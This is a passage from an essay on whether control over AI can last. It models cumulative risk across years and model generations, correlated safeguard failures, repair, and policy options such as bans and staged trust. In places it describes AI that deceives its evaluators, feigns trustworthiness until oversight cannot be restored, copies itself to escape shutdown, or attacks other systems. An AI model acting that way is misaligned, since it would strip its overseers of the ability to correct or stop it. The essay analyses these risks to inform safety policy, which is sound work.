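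In a chain of AIs, $n$ is the number of generations instead of years, and generations can be much shorter. A company that replaces its best model twice a year goes through 20 generations in a decade. If each new model has a 1 percent chance of ending up with bad aims that its overseers don't notice, the chance of this happening at least once in the decade is about 18 percent. At 5 percent per model, it is about 64 percent. Risk also adds up across developers. Ten companies that each run an independent risk of 0.1 percent a year have a combined risk of about 1 percent a year.

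In a Nautilus magazine article, Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt argue that safety has to hold for every decade ahead, because humanity could last for billions of years. By the formula, a 90 percent chance of getting through a billion years requires a yearly risk of about one in ten billion, and nobody could test whether a system was that reliable.

### Risks that rise or fall

The formula assumes the same risk every year. As with coups, the chance of ever failing can stay small if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. Each case below starts with a 1 percent risk in the first year.

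| What happens to the yearly risk | Chance of failure within a century | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---:|---:|
| It stays the same | 63% | 100% |
| It falls by a hundredth each year | 47% | 63% |
| It falls by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| It halves each year | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Control can't be permanent if the yearly risk of losing it falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first year, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on. The risk falls towards zero, but so slowly that overseers are certain to lose control eventually. Yet they would have about an 87 percent chance of keeping control for the first million years. Such an AI would be impossible to control "for good", but hardly anyone would worry about it. It is more useful to ask how likely a failure is within a period that people care about.

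The risk can also rise, because each new AI may be harder to control than the last. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent and grows by a tenth every year, the chance of at least one failure is about 15 percent after 30 years and 70 percent after 50. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. But the paper points out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate, since the safeguards may still have some margin.

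### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often hope to lower the risk by combining safeguards, but these may share weaknesses and all fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

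Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Suppose one cause has a 1 percent chance of disabling every safeguard at once, and otherwise each fails independently 10 percent of the time. Three safeguards would then all fail about 1.1 percent of the time, and thirty would still all fail about 1 percent of the time. An AI that was very good at deception might be such a cause, because it could fool both the people questioning it and the people scoring its answers.

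Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them can fail for the same reasons. For example, a sudden jump in capability could take an AI beyond the level at which several techniques work. They suggest that a fairly unreliable safeguard may deserve more research than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons from the rest.

Across years, by contrast, a common cause of failure lowers the total risk. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an AI's developers used a flawed method, which gives a 10 percent risk of failure every year, and a nine in ten chance that they used a sound one, which never fails. The risk in the first year is 1 percent. If every year carried an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of a failure within a century would be about 63 percent. Here it is only about 10 percent, because a sound method stays sound. Fifty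 years without a failure would also be strong evidence that the method was sound, unless a flawed AI would wait for a good opportunity. The long-term risk is less reassuring if developers replace the AI every six months, since each replacement could introduce a new flaw.

### Why societies survive their failures

Societies often fail to control individuals, but few of these failures are permanent. A thief can steal only a limited amount, and leaves the police and the courts intact. Even dictators eventually die. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years after winning a civil war, and the country held free elections within two years of his death in 1975.

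If $p$ is the yearly risk of a failure and $f$ is the share of failures that nobody can repair, the yearly risk of a final failure is $p\times f$. With a 1 percent risk of failure and one failure in ten beyond repair, the risk of a final failure is 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent in a century. A society that lost control of something every other year would have only a 5 percent chance of a final failure in a century if it could repair 999 failures out of 1,000. Repair also helps when each AI trains the next. If overseers catch nine out of ten flawed models before using them to train others, a 5 percent risk per model falls to 0.5 percent, and the risk over 20 generations falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent.

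Chin and colleagues think that humanity has been resilient because it consists of many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. AI could make them more likely to fail together. They cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for connecting business software to language models. If thousands of offices make decisions with the same few models, they may all make the same mistake at the same time.

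The failures of 2026 could be repaired. OpenAI could shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face because it still controlled the computers they ran on. Hunt and Yampolskiy expect a superintelligence to copy itself onto computers elsewhere and to anticipate attempts to switch it off. Such an AI would be much harder to stop and, unlike Franco, would not grow old.

Losing control of an AI would not necessarily end humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They argue that each needs its own explanation. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive.

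A permanent loss of influence seems to need fewer extra steps, and could happen while people stayed alive and well off. People might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. Delegation doesn't lead to this if people keep the power to reverse it and some way to manage without the AI. But preventing a loss of influence and recovering from one may depend on the same institutions, so whatever defeats prevention could also defeat recovery.

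Overseers can also learn from repairable failures, so the risk is more likely to fall if AIs' faults appear while the AIs are still too weak to do permanent damage.

### Not building it

Hunt and Yampolskiy want developers to pause because they don't think partial safety is good enough when the stakes are so high. They think safer AI would still be like Russian roulette with a live round in almost every chamber.

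In a more detailed alternative, Aguirre proposes that governments prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. They would limit the computing power used to train and run models, and hold developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for any harm. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips this computing requires, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits through those companies.

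Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties and which people can control. He expects such tools to greatly improve medicine and science. He also does not rule out building more independent systems later, once people know how to do so safely.

The main difficulty is that a ban requires people to control one another, perhaps for a very long time. A 1 percent chance each year that someone secretly builds a superhuman AI means a 63 percent chance that it happens within a century. The temptation to build one would be strong. Aguirre himself writes that companies hope to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and that governments fear their rivals will get there first. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make AI safe. They note that building only AI as weak as 2010 systems would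 prevent a catastrophe, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse to accept it.

Still, a breach of the ban would often be easier to repair than the escape of a superhuman AI. Inspectors might discover an illegal data centre before anyone had finished training a model there, and the offenders would be human. The ban would become harder to enforce if researchers found ways to train the same models with fewer chips.

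Aguirre's ban also has to last only until people learn to build such systems safely. But if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, the ban would have to be permanent. Risk would then accumulate as it does with permanent control of an AI, and the ban couldn't offer the certainty that Yampolskiy and Hunt demand.

### Trusting it later, or from the start

Another possibility is to control an AI only until people have good reason to trust its motives, as parents do with their children. This exposes people to the risk of losing control for a much shorter time. Suppose they control an AI for ten years, with a 1 percent risk of failure each year, and then trust it, with a 20 percent chance that they have misjudged it. The chance that something goes wrong is

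$$1-0.99^{10}\times 0.8\approx 28\%,$$

compared with 63 percent for a century of control.

But this comparison leaves out whether a failure can be repaired. If people could repair nine out of ten failures of control but could never undo a mistaken decision to trust the AI, the chance of a permanent failure would be about 21 percent with the handover and 10 percent with a century of control. Handing over power therefore makes sense only if people can judge the AI much better than assumed here, or if they are bad at repairing failures of control.

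The strongest objection to making control temporary is that people may never be able to judge well enough whether an AI is trustworthy, since nobody can safely test it with a real opportunity to take over. People could hand over power in stages and take it back if the AI misused it. That would expose a careless or impatient AI, but one that was only pretending to be trustworthy could wait until nobody could take the power back.

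A trustworthy AI would also have to decide whether to build more capable successors, and each successor could go wrong. The AI might be better than people at preventing this, or wise enough to stop building them. But putting it in charge wouldn't by itself remove the risk.

Some people would rather give AIs good motives from the start. Hinton, for example, asks for something like maternal instincts. Hunt's more philosophical proposal is to give at least some AIs a basic benevolence and an interest in great questions that may never have a final answer. Such an AI would value people and other living things as part of the mystery.

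He and Yampolskiy admit that nobody could guarantee that every developer would teach its AIs this way, or that the AIs would keep these values. A superintelligent AI might rewrite itself or persuade people to rewrite it. They compare this to how people have overcome their evolutionary programming and learned to care about all of humanity, not just their family or tribe.

This comparison is less worrying than they intend, because the change made people kinder. An AI that really cared about people would also have a reason to go on caring, just as a loving father wouldn't take a pill that made him indifferent to his children. The lack of a guarantee is a bigger problem. Parents raise some children badly, and society copes because each is one person among billions. It might not cope with one badly raised superhuman AI, so relying on good motives alone leaves very little room for error.

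### Controlling what matters instead

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set and achieve goals, and would protect that ability whether or not people can command the AI. They regard some loss of control as normal, and want people to be able to notice a failure, limit the damage and set new goals.

One of their examples is the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant reportedly did the work of 700 customer service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant did well on routine questions, but service got much worse in unusual cases. Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs too far and promised to hire people again. Klarna could fix the mistake because people could still do the work.

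Chin and colleagues therefore recommend giving AIs more responsibility in small steps, and taking some back once an AI does a job worse than whatever it replaced. At a larger scale, they suggest copying the rules for banks whose collapse could damage the whole financial system. Regulators sort these banks into five categories and require larger reserves in the higher ones. They keep the top category empty to deter the biggest banks from growing further. Governments could similarly place heavier obligations on AI companies as more of society comes to depend on them, and help new competitors enter the market.

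This is a sensible way to deal with AIs like Klarna's assistant. But Chin and colleagues acknowledge that much of the debate concerns AIs that could completely undermine human oversight, and that if this happened, no amount of control over human institutions would preserve people's ability to reach their goals. Encouraging competition might even make things worse. Having more developers reduces dependence on any one of them, which helps when failures can be repaired. But if a single company's failure could be permanent, each additional company building superhuman AI adds another chance of one.

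### Whether permanent control would be right

All of this assumes that people would be entitled to control an AI for ever if they could. The philosopher Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, questions that assumption. He argues that self-control is good, perhaps even in itself, whereas trying to control another adult is usually wrong in itself. If an AI were a person in the moral sense, giving up control could be dangerous, but keeping it could be wrong.

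Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours and is more concerned about robots that look and behave like people. He argues that complete control over such a robot could symbolise one person controlling another, and so be distasteful even if the robot felt nothing. He would avoid building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as helping autistic children in therapy. He prefers AIs that people can regard as extensions of themselves, because controlling such an AI would be a kind of self-control.

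Another philosopher, Daniela Vacek, replied in 2023 that people neither need nor want *complete* control. Even a jealous man who tries to decide whom his girlfriend meets doesn't want to decide how often she blinks. Vacek thinks people reasonably want "considerable" control over AI, and that considerable control over another person is often fine. For example, an employer can check that employees do their work, and a teacher can stop pupils cheating. Such control becomes wrong when it goes beyond the role, as it would if the employer tried to dictate an employee's religion.

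Vacek's reply shows that controlling an AI need not be wrong even if the AI is a person. But the control in these examples can end, since pupils leave school and employees can resign. Employers are also not allowed to rewrite an employee's motives, whereas developers routinely do something like this when they retrain AIs. If a superhuman AI were a person, these examples would justify limited, temporary control much more easily than permanent control over what it wants.
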